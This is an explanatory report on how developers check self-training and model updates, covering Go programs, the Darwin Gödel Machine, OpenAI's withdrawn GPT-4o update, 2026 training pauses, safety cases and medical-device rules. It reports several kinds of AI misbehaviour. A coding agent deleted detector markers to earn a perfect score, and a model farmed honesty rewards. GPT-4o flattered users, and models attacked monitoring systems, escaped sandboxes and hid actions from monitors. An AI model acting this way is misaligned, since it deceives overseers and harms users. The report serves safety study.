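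A new network trained on ten million unverified answers did worse than the network that produced them. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also weakened the verifier so that it kept every right answer and a fraction of the wrong ones. Training began to help at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, where the verifier let through 54% of wrong answers. At that point, about two thirds of the remaining training data was still wrong. The formula predicts a stricter threshold of about 0.8 for a model with this error rate. The difference may arise because wrong eigenvalues scatter in many directions, while a wrong yes-or-no label can only be the opposite of the right one.

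A better model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries, a Llama-2 model wrote the summaries, and either the same model or the newer Llama-3 chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices were about as useful as random selection. Training on Llama-2's own choices produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose summaries that were easy to learn from, and that the larger set of news articles also supplied new information. Developers considering a stronger language model as a judge can estimate $\phi$ and $\psi$ on a small sample with known answers before training.

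All of this applies to a single round of training. Over repeated rounds, the model may learn to produce the errors that its verifier misses. $\psi$ would then rise, and an estimate from the first round would be too optimistic.

### Go programs with and without an acceptance test

The best-known acceptance test in self-training comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. DeepMind dropped the test within months. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used this output to look ahead and usually found better moves. The network then learned to imitate the search and to predict the winner.

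After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It became the new best player, and generated the games for further training, only if it won at least 55% of them, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A rejected network continued training without being rolled back and could try again 1,000 steps later, so a false rejection caused a delay but no loss of progress.

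KataGo, a later open program, kept a milder version of the requirement. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a 2019 paper describing KataGo, sets it at 100 wins in 200 games. The two thresholds give very different probabilities of passing.

| True chance of winning a game | AlphaGo Zero's test (220 of 400) | KataGo's test (100 of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 53% |
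| 52.5% | 17% | 78% |
| 55% | 52% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's test rarely accepts a network that is no better, but it also rejects five out of six networks with a small but real advantage. KataGo's test accepts most improved networks and rejects most that are clearly worse, so it is more of a check for damage.

Other projects have used variants of the same idea. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a Go program that trains its network to win by as many points as possible but tests candidates on how many games they win, again with a threshold of 55% in 400 games. The test will therefore detect when training improves the score margin without increasing the number of wins. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019), the match continues until a confidence interval shows that one player is better or becomes narrow without showing a winner.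 Because the interval is checked after each game, the confidence level is no longer exactly 95%, as the paper notes.

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that Silver and colleagues introduced in December 2017, keeps a single network, updates it continually and always uses the latest version to generate games, without first testing it. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It also beat Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

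This is good evidence that self-training can succeed without an acceptance test, but it doesn't show that dropping the test made the program stronger. AlphaZero also used different training hardware and settings, and it didn't train on eight rotated and reflected versions of each position, as AlphaGo Zero did. These changes could have helped or hurt AlphaZero. Its opponent was also much weaker than the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained for much longer.

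Facebook's researchers later rebuilt the method as an open program. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a main training run of 20 million games without an acceptance test. An earlier prototype, trained with a hybrid of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero methods, set the program's 20–0 record against top professionals. In support of AlphaZero's result, the final network from the main run was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, which corresponds to winning roughly 70% of games between them.

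Tian and colleagues observed large swings in the network's strength during the run. They compared saved versions with one another and released the one from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million instead of the last. Their program trained without an acceptance test, but they did test before release, and they could choose an earlier version because they had kept the old ones.

They also found that a common way of tracking progress, rating each saved network by its games against the one just before, had missed a decline. That rating rose steadily, but a rating based on matches between all the saved networks showed a loss of skill between steps 300,000 and 400,000. A network can beat its predecessor and still lose to older ones if it has learned to exploit a weakness that only the predecessor had. AlphaGo Zero's test compares a candidate with a single opponent, so it could miss the same problem. The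 simulations of diagnostic software described earlier also suggested comparing a candidate with several earlier versions.

### Why Go may not need the test

Go makes unchecked updates unusually safe, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the program:

- The rules determine the winner exactly. The network's opinion affects which moves it tries, but it cannot turn a lost game into a won one, whereas a majority vote can reward a wrong answer.
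- The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so the training targets tend to be ahead of the model. When a language model imitates its own solutions, only the selection makes the data better than the model.
- A network that gets worse plays against itself, and some of its new mistakes lose games. Those games then become training data against the mistakes.
- Only one ability matters. A stronger Go player has no translation to forget.
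- Nobody depends on the versions in between. If a network plays badly for a day and then recovers, no user has lost anything.

The training data also changes slowly. ELF OpenGo trained on its latest 500,000 games and added about 13 for each training step, so replacing them all took about 38,000 steps. A bad network could contribute only a small share of the games before a better one replaced it. This probably gives some of the protection that an acceptance test would, though none of these comparisons measured how much.

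A player trained under exact rules can still have exploitable weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents built to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had an acceptance test throughout its training, but the test matched candidates only against other versions of KataGo. If both networks have the same blind spot, neither is likely to exploit it and so reveal it. A test against outside opponents could have revealed such a blind spot. A language model that passes only tests written by its predecessor would have the same problem.

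### Keeping every working version

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps many versions of the agent, including some that are worse than their predecessors, whereas AlphaGo Zero's test selects only the best one. The language model inside the agent stays fixed, so the results apply to changes in the scaffold, the code around the model, and not to changes in the model's weights.

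The system starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each step, it picks an agent from the archive, preferring those with high scores and few working descendants, and has that agent change its own code. The new version then works on programming tasks from a benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen. After 80 changes, the researchers take the agent with the best score.

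They also ran versions of the system with one part changed. The table shows the best score on subsets of the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
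| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version that kept only the latest working agent is the closest to an unchecked loop. It made almost no progress, because a bad change left it with a worse agent to make the next one. The version that always built on the best agent works more like a strict acceptance test, and it did far better. The full system did better still, because its best agent had two ancestors whose scores had dropped. A rule against building on agents with lower scores would have prevented that agent from being developed through those ancestors.

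This result is evidence against strict acceptance tests only during the search. Keeping weaker versions in the archive harms no one if users never receive them. Developers can experiment with many versions and still apply a strict test to the one they release, much as Tian and colleagues did.

The archive's one entry requirement was also essential. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full system generated could still edit code, so nearly half of the changes broke this basic ability. A crude test on ten tasks was enough to catch this damage. If a single agent had adopted every change, and each had carried the same independent risk, its chance of still being able to edit code after ten changes would have been about one in 800.

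Two features of the comparison favour the full system. First, all versions made the same number of changes, but the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the version without an archive and the one with a fixed starting agent cost about $10,000 each. Second, the researchers reported the best agent's score on the same tasks they had used to choose it. On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points on the selection tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This was still a large improvement, and three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

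### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also applied the system to a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a tool's output and wrote as if the tool had run. To detect this, the agent's code inserted special markers whenever a tool ran. Markers in the model's own text therefore showed that it had imitated a tool call. Agents earned up to 2 points for avoiding the fault.

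One agent scored 1.67 after a series of genuine improvements, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the starting code. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, and the model could go on inventing results.

The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they report that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. But the detector depended on markers inside code that the agents could edit. Protecting an evaluator requires protecting everything that produces its evidence, and here the researchers had protected only the part that computed the score. An acceptance test based on this score would have favored the cheating agent. The researchers found the problem by reading the change, which the archive had preserved.

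### Limits on the size of a change

Instead of testing for damage afterwards, developers can try to prevent it by limiting how much a round changes the model. One way is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights alone. For a weight matrix $W$, a common design uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. With $r = 16$ and a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

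An adapter limits the number of independent directions in which training can change a weight matrix, but not the size of the change in each direction. The VSI experiments used adapters with $r = 16$ and merged them into the model after every round, so the limit rose by 16 directions per round and reached 80 after five. The unverified model still fell below its starting score. In the experiment of Xu and colleagues, which also trained only added weights, STaR lost 106 borderline problems. Adapters did not prevent these losses, but they may have reduced them, since neither study included full training for comparison.

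Another approach is a penalty on distance from an earlier model. Its effect over several rounds depends on which earlier model the developers choose. Take a single weight that starts at 0, and suppose mathematics training alone would move it to 1. With a penalty, training minimises

$$(\theta - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^2$$

where $\theta$ is the weight, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ its value in the reference model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight ends up halfway between the reference and 1. If the reference is always the original model, the weight stays at 0.5 however many rounds follow. If it is the incumbent, the weight moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the penalty merely delays the full change. This is the bio-creep problem again, with weights in place of test scores. But a fixed reference also blocks useful learning, which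 is why developers may be tempted to update it.

The distance a model has moved is a poor measure of harm. In the weight-editing experiments, changes to a tiny fraction of the weights greatly improved one model and disabled another. A penalty works better if it protects the weights or features that a particular ability needs. Liu, Fu and Ho's safety anchors protected refusals in this way, though the model then also refused some harmless requests.

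Replay preserves the old ability more directly, by mixing old training examples with the new ones. The old examples provide a gradient towards that ability, while adapters and general penalties only limit changes to the weights. In the 250-million-parameter model described earlier, a mixture of equal parts old and new examples completely prevented forgetting. It also doubled the training needed for the same number of mathematics examples, although a smaller share of old examples may be enough in other cases.

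Replay is therefore the most promising of the three methods for the translation problem, provided the developers still have good translations and remember to include them in the training. Replay protects the abilities its data covers, and an adapter or a penalty may give weaker protection to abilities that nobody listed, so it makes sense to combine them with replay. A damage check is still needed to find out whether the combination worked.

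### What rollback cannot undo

Saving old versions takes little storage. A copy of the VSI model is about eight gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But restoring a copy resets only the model, so three kinds of damage can remain.

Restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo actions the model may already have taken. The customer-service agent that learned to give improper refunds had paid them before anyone could restore its earlier memory. The Go programs played only against themselves, VSI only solved exercises, and Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, so mistakes in these experiments could be undone more completely than those of a deployed system.

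The model may also have produced training data. If ELF OpenGo's developers had restored an older network because the latest one had a serious fault, the faulty network's games would still have been among the 500,000 that the restored one trained on. Keeping old data helps to prevent model collapse, but it also keeps bad data in use after the model that produced it has been replaced. Developers can remove such data only if they recorded which version produced each example. If the model's answers have spread outside the company, removing them may no longer be possible.

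Damage is hardest to repair when nobody notices it until later rounds have built on it. Suppose VSI's third round had ruined the model's translation and nobody had tested translation until the end of the fifth. Going back to the second version would restore translation but lower the mathematics score from 91.0% to 86.7%. The developers could instead subtract the third round's adapter from the final weights, but the fourth and fifth rounds' updates were calculated with that adapter in place and might not work without it. They could also retrain the second version on the later rounds' solutions, but these might damage translation again even though the mathematics is correct.

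An archive makes this less of a problem because it holds other branches that never included the faulty change. The Darwin Gödel Machine can continue from one of them. Developers who train a single line of models can only go back to an earlier version, so they have more reason to run damage checks early.

### What the checks cost

The computing needed for a check varies greatly. VSI's reasoning checks took about ten minutes of CPU time per round, far less computing than it took to generate some 60,000 solutions and train on half of them. If the comparison holds up, adding these checks made the final model five points better than using the answer check alone. For mathematics and code, where such verifiers exist, there is little economic reason not to use them.

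Acceptance tests in Go took more computation but were still practical. The program in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* played 2,000 training games per cycle and then 400 test games, so testing took one game in six. At ELF OpenGo's rate of generating games, AlphaGo Zero's test would have added about 3% more games. AlphaZero avoided the extra computation and delay by skipping the test. On the available evidence, the strict test was not worthwhile in Go, although a final comparison before release was.

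For the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing was probably the main expense. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If the 41 or so working agents each took that test and the broken ones took only the first ten tasks, testing cost about $16,600 of the $22,000 total. Testing was worth the expense in the sense that versions with less selection improved much less. However, those versions did not get the same budget, and the money saved on evaluation could have bought them more attempts.

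The amount of testing needed for a broad damage check is the least certain. VSI's tests covered only mathematics, the Go programs had a single ability to protect, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation covered only programming. In all three, the test measured the ability that training was meant to improve. Checking for losses in other abilities takes far more data per unit of training, as the experiment by Xu and colleagues illustrates. Testing whole abilities instead of individual problems would take less data. Testing a few hundred translations after each round would probably reveal a fall from 80% to 72%, but detecting a loss of one point would take many thousands.

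## Deployed systems and the rules for changing them

Companies have published accounts of model updates they withdrew and training runs they stopped, and regulators have written rules for AI products that keep changing after they go on sale. These sources show what developers check and which faults those checks missed. They don't show how often unchecked updates cause harm, because nobody released the same updates without checks for comparison, and companies have little reason to write about an unchecked update that did no damage.

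### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's developers designed, trained and approved the update, so the case is evidence about checking updates for damage and rolling them back, not about self-training itself.

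OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the withdrawal, attributed the fault to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

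A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.4 points more than a flattering one, and each of three new signals gives the flattering answer 0.6 points more. Each new signal gets a weight of 15%, taken from the main reward's weight. With one new signal, the honest answer still leads by 0.25, and with two it leads by 0.10. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, a reversal that a developer would have missed by testing the signals one at a time.

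OpenAI also tested the combined model, which generally scored well on stored test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But such tests measure reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people would score well. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

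The only warning came from some of the expert testers who try out each new model, who said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It is hard to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen the need to check for sycophancy, because its own specification of how its models should behave has a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025). As in the translation example, the damage check left out something that the developers already knew they wanted to keep.

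The rollback worked, but it took time. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have made the service unstable. Some users had the faulty model for four or five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI observes that many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but neither account includes an estimate of how many people acted on the faulty model's answers.

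Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional trial phase with volunteers and better notice of small updates. Giving impressions more weight would have stopped this release, but it may also stop good ones. Judging the rule would require knowing how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI does not report. It says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Withdrawing one update out of so few suggests that the checks were not very reliable, but because all of the updates were checked, the number does not show how unchecked updates would turn out.

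### Training that laboratories stopped in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI also interrupted ongoing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in many "environments". Each environment combines a setting, such as a simulated computer, with a way of scoring the result. As with Cursor's Composer, the score usually comes from outside the model, so this is only partly self-training. A faulty score can lead to reward hacking.

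Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in the middle of training. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and was collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version that had not yet learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing. This is close to a checked round, although the account mentions only signs that people noticed, not a test with a threshold fixed in advance. The loss was small because staff noticed the problem early. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had detected reward hacking only late in training.

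By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from exploitable scores to broken tasks, and each had to pass a new review before returning to use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automatic warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use. OpenAI had made the opposite mistake with GPT-4o by trusting measurements over people's judgment.

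The pauses from July onwards followed incidents in which the companies' models reached computer systems they were not supposed to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) cover the company's first pauses, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI on the last pause.

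| Company | What it stopped | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still off at the end of August | New automatic monitoring or, for some, a manual review |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
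| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs to flaws that its own agents found when told to break out |

Most of these conditions protect the outside world from a model in training and are not damage checks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran one comparison that resembles a damage check. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would attack those systems instead of doing the exercise. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests with its safeguards switched off, and Astra never did. Such tests often come from earlier failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes faults that a small group of employees encountered while using a model built for long tasks, and that the existing tests had missed.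 The company withdrew access, turned the faults into new tests and improved the training before letting a limited group back in.

OpenAI now also monitors the model's reasoning and actions during training. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can now halt research models' output within 35 seconds of the order. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use it watches. That is expensive for a company that spends heavily on computing, but it is proportionally far less computing than Xu and colleagues used to find individual lost problems.

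Anthropic also tried to find out what training would do without its filters. It trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked systems outside its task, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. This is good evidence that training on flawed environments can do serious damage. It doesn't show how much damage ordinary unfiltered training would do, because perhaps one environment in ten is flawed there, while all 80 were flawed here.

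Outsiders differ on how significant the pauses are. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls them substantial but notes that neither company stopped altogether. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), thinks the length of a delay matters less than whether a laboratory gives itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has done so. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a separate review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had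 not verified this.

A company that stops also loses ground to its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI gave this as a reason for shared standards. The standards would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed agreed levels of capability. One proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. It also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training of new models by six weeks. Anthropic says the delay was unrelated to any incident, so although it may have been useful, it can't count as a response to a failed check.

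### Safety cases for training

A company can also require a decision before training continues, even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no large reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments. OpenAI wants one for a model that is still changing, which is harder because the argument has to cover what the model may become during the run.

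In the mathematics example, the developers might argue in a safety case that the run will not weaken refusals. They would need evidence, such as results from earlier runs on similar data, and would have to state how often they will test refusals and which result will stop the run. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. The argument may still be wrong if the new data differs from the old in a way nobody anticipated.

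The proposal resembles a checked round in several ways. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists a review of training data by agents and people, penalties for exploiting the scoring, and agent records that nobody can alter. Under the proposal, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to make it look good. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

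IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Those responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Because rolling back a faulty model does not undo its effects elsewhere, another recommendation is that developers be able to trace everything the model was used for, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo those effects too.

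In September, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced them. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. So the rules have had some effect. But everyone with a veto works for the company, which has a commercial interest in the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can also reject its internal safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. These reviewers may be well protected from the model but still exposed to commercial pressure.

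### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have more experience in approving changes from outside. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Under a law of December 2022, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company may then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

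- The description of modifications lists specific changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It also states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks and the measures that keep test data out of training.
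- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The third part deals with the kind of problem that OpenAI ran into with GPT-4o, where changes that looked good individually did harm together.

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. It detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. Its plan allows retraining on images from new X-ray machines. A retrained version must show a gain in detection, and the company must rule out, with 95% confidence, a drop of more than two percentage points in the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. The plan applies this limit relative to both the current version and the one first authorised, to prevent small losses from accumulating over successive updates, a problem known as bio-creep.

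The company tests its first candidate on 500 patients with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without. Detection rises from 450 cases to 470, enough for a pass. Of the healthy patients, the candidate clears 10 that the current version wrongly flagged, but wrongly flags 25 that the current version cleared. With $b = 10$, $c = 25$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the lower limit for the change is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} - 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx -0.025$$

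The observed loss is 1.5 points, but the true loss could be as large as 2.5, so the candidate fails. Hospitals keep the current version, which misses more collapsed lungs. The company retrains the program and tests a second candidate on new patients. This one detects 15 more cases than the current version, newly clears 9 healthy patients and wrongly flags 12. The true loss could now be as large as about 1.1 points, so the company can release the update without another FDA review. The plan covers only adults, so if the company later wants the program to read children's X-rays, it has to apply again, however good the results are.

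The FDA has authorised AI devices with such plans, so companies do find them usable, but there is little evidence about what happens after authorisation. A device's public summary dates from its authorisation, before the company has used the plan. It can outline the permitted changes, but it can't show how many candidate updates later failed, how many reached patients or whether those patients did better. The simulations by Feng and colleagues give a better idea of how an approval rule behaves over many updates, but the patients and the developer's proposals were artificial.

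### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, however, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

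This gives providers a reason to plan their updates, but the outside check can be weaker than the FDA's. For most of the uses the Act itself lists, including recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody else has to approve the list of planned changes. The Act also doesn't prescribe a protocol for each change. Article 9 requires testing against predefined metrics and thresholds before a system goes on the market, which amounts to an acceptance test for the first version.

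Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Suppose a recruitment program chooses 100 applicants for interview, 60 from one university and 40 from another, although applicants from both are equally good. Half of each group get jobs. The program then learns from the list of people hired, 60% of whom come from the first university, which seems to confirm its original preference. The list doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have done. Every hiring record is accurate, so checking the records for errors would not help. An employer could break the loop by interviewing some applicants at random and testing the program on how they do.

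A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, the Act's two articles can't provide evidence about whether such duties reduce harm. They also don't cover much of what this technology does. A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so an update like the one to GPT-4o would not necessarily fall under them.

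### A protocol that extends to weight edits

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, have written rules of their own for Tantular Cyber, an open-source program that searches code for security flaws on the user's own computer. Conventional scanners decide which flaws to report. A small language model then explains them in Indonesian, but it can't add, remove or alter a finding. The researchers want to improve this model in repeated cycles. Each cycle starts with the cheapest and most reversible kind of change and moves to the next only if measurements show that the cheaper one is not enough:

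1. Reword the prompt or change the sampling settings.
2. Change the evidence and context that the model sees.
3. Train an adapter on licensed data.
4. Edit the weights directly. The researchers must first replicate the published edit that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from repeating itself, and they need an editable copy of Tantular's weights. The edit must also do better than a prompt change and an adapter on the same test items.

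A candidate must pass a set of mandatory tests before any gain counts. For example, it must not leak any of the fake passwords planted in the test code, make more request errors or do worse on the safety checks, and the scanners' findings must stay byte-for-byte identical. An independent evaluator controls the test data and keeps it hidden from whoever proposes changes. If a candidate passes, a review board decides whether to make it the default, offer it as an option or reject it. No member may be the only reviewer of their own research. The cycle runs automatically until the board's review, but no model reaches users without the board's approval.

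None of this has happened yet. The results so far describe the starting point and two prompt-level experiments. On 33 synthetic test cases, the scanners found 43 of 47 flaws and raised 8 false alarms. The explanations were much weaker, with only 57% referring solely to things in the evidence the model had seen, compared with 95% for Qwen3 8B. A shorter prompt appeared to raise this rate from 56% to 72%. But the researchers rejected it because it made the repair advice worse in 12 of 80 cases and better in none, and a rule fixed in advance allowed no more than one net loss. They later found that the shorter prompt had led the model to cite nothing in 8 cases, which the original scoring had left out. Counting those as failures lowers the 72% to 65%.

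The baseline work also exposed two faults in the testing. During one comparison, the program that ran the models replaced two model files on its own, so the first answers came from one file and the rest from another. An acceptance test is useless if developers don't know which version they tested. The researchers also can't reproduce their published figure of 57%, because they didn't keep the individual answers. They now plan to record the exact model file before and after every answer, and to measure a new baseline before they test any candidate.

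The first cycle will cover only the first two steps and change no weights. The researchers have not yet trained an adapter, edited any weights or begun the replication. They call the protocol preregistered, meaning that they commit to the method before seeing results, but they have not set some of its thresholds, including how large an improvement must be. An independent evaluator is to set these before any candidate runs. If neither of the first two steps works, the second cycle moves on to adapters. The scanners are already separate from the model, so a bad update that got past every gate and the review board could give users misleading explanations but could not hide a flaw the scanners had found.
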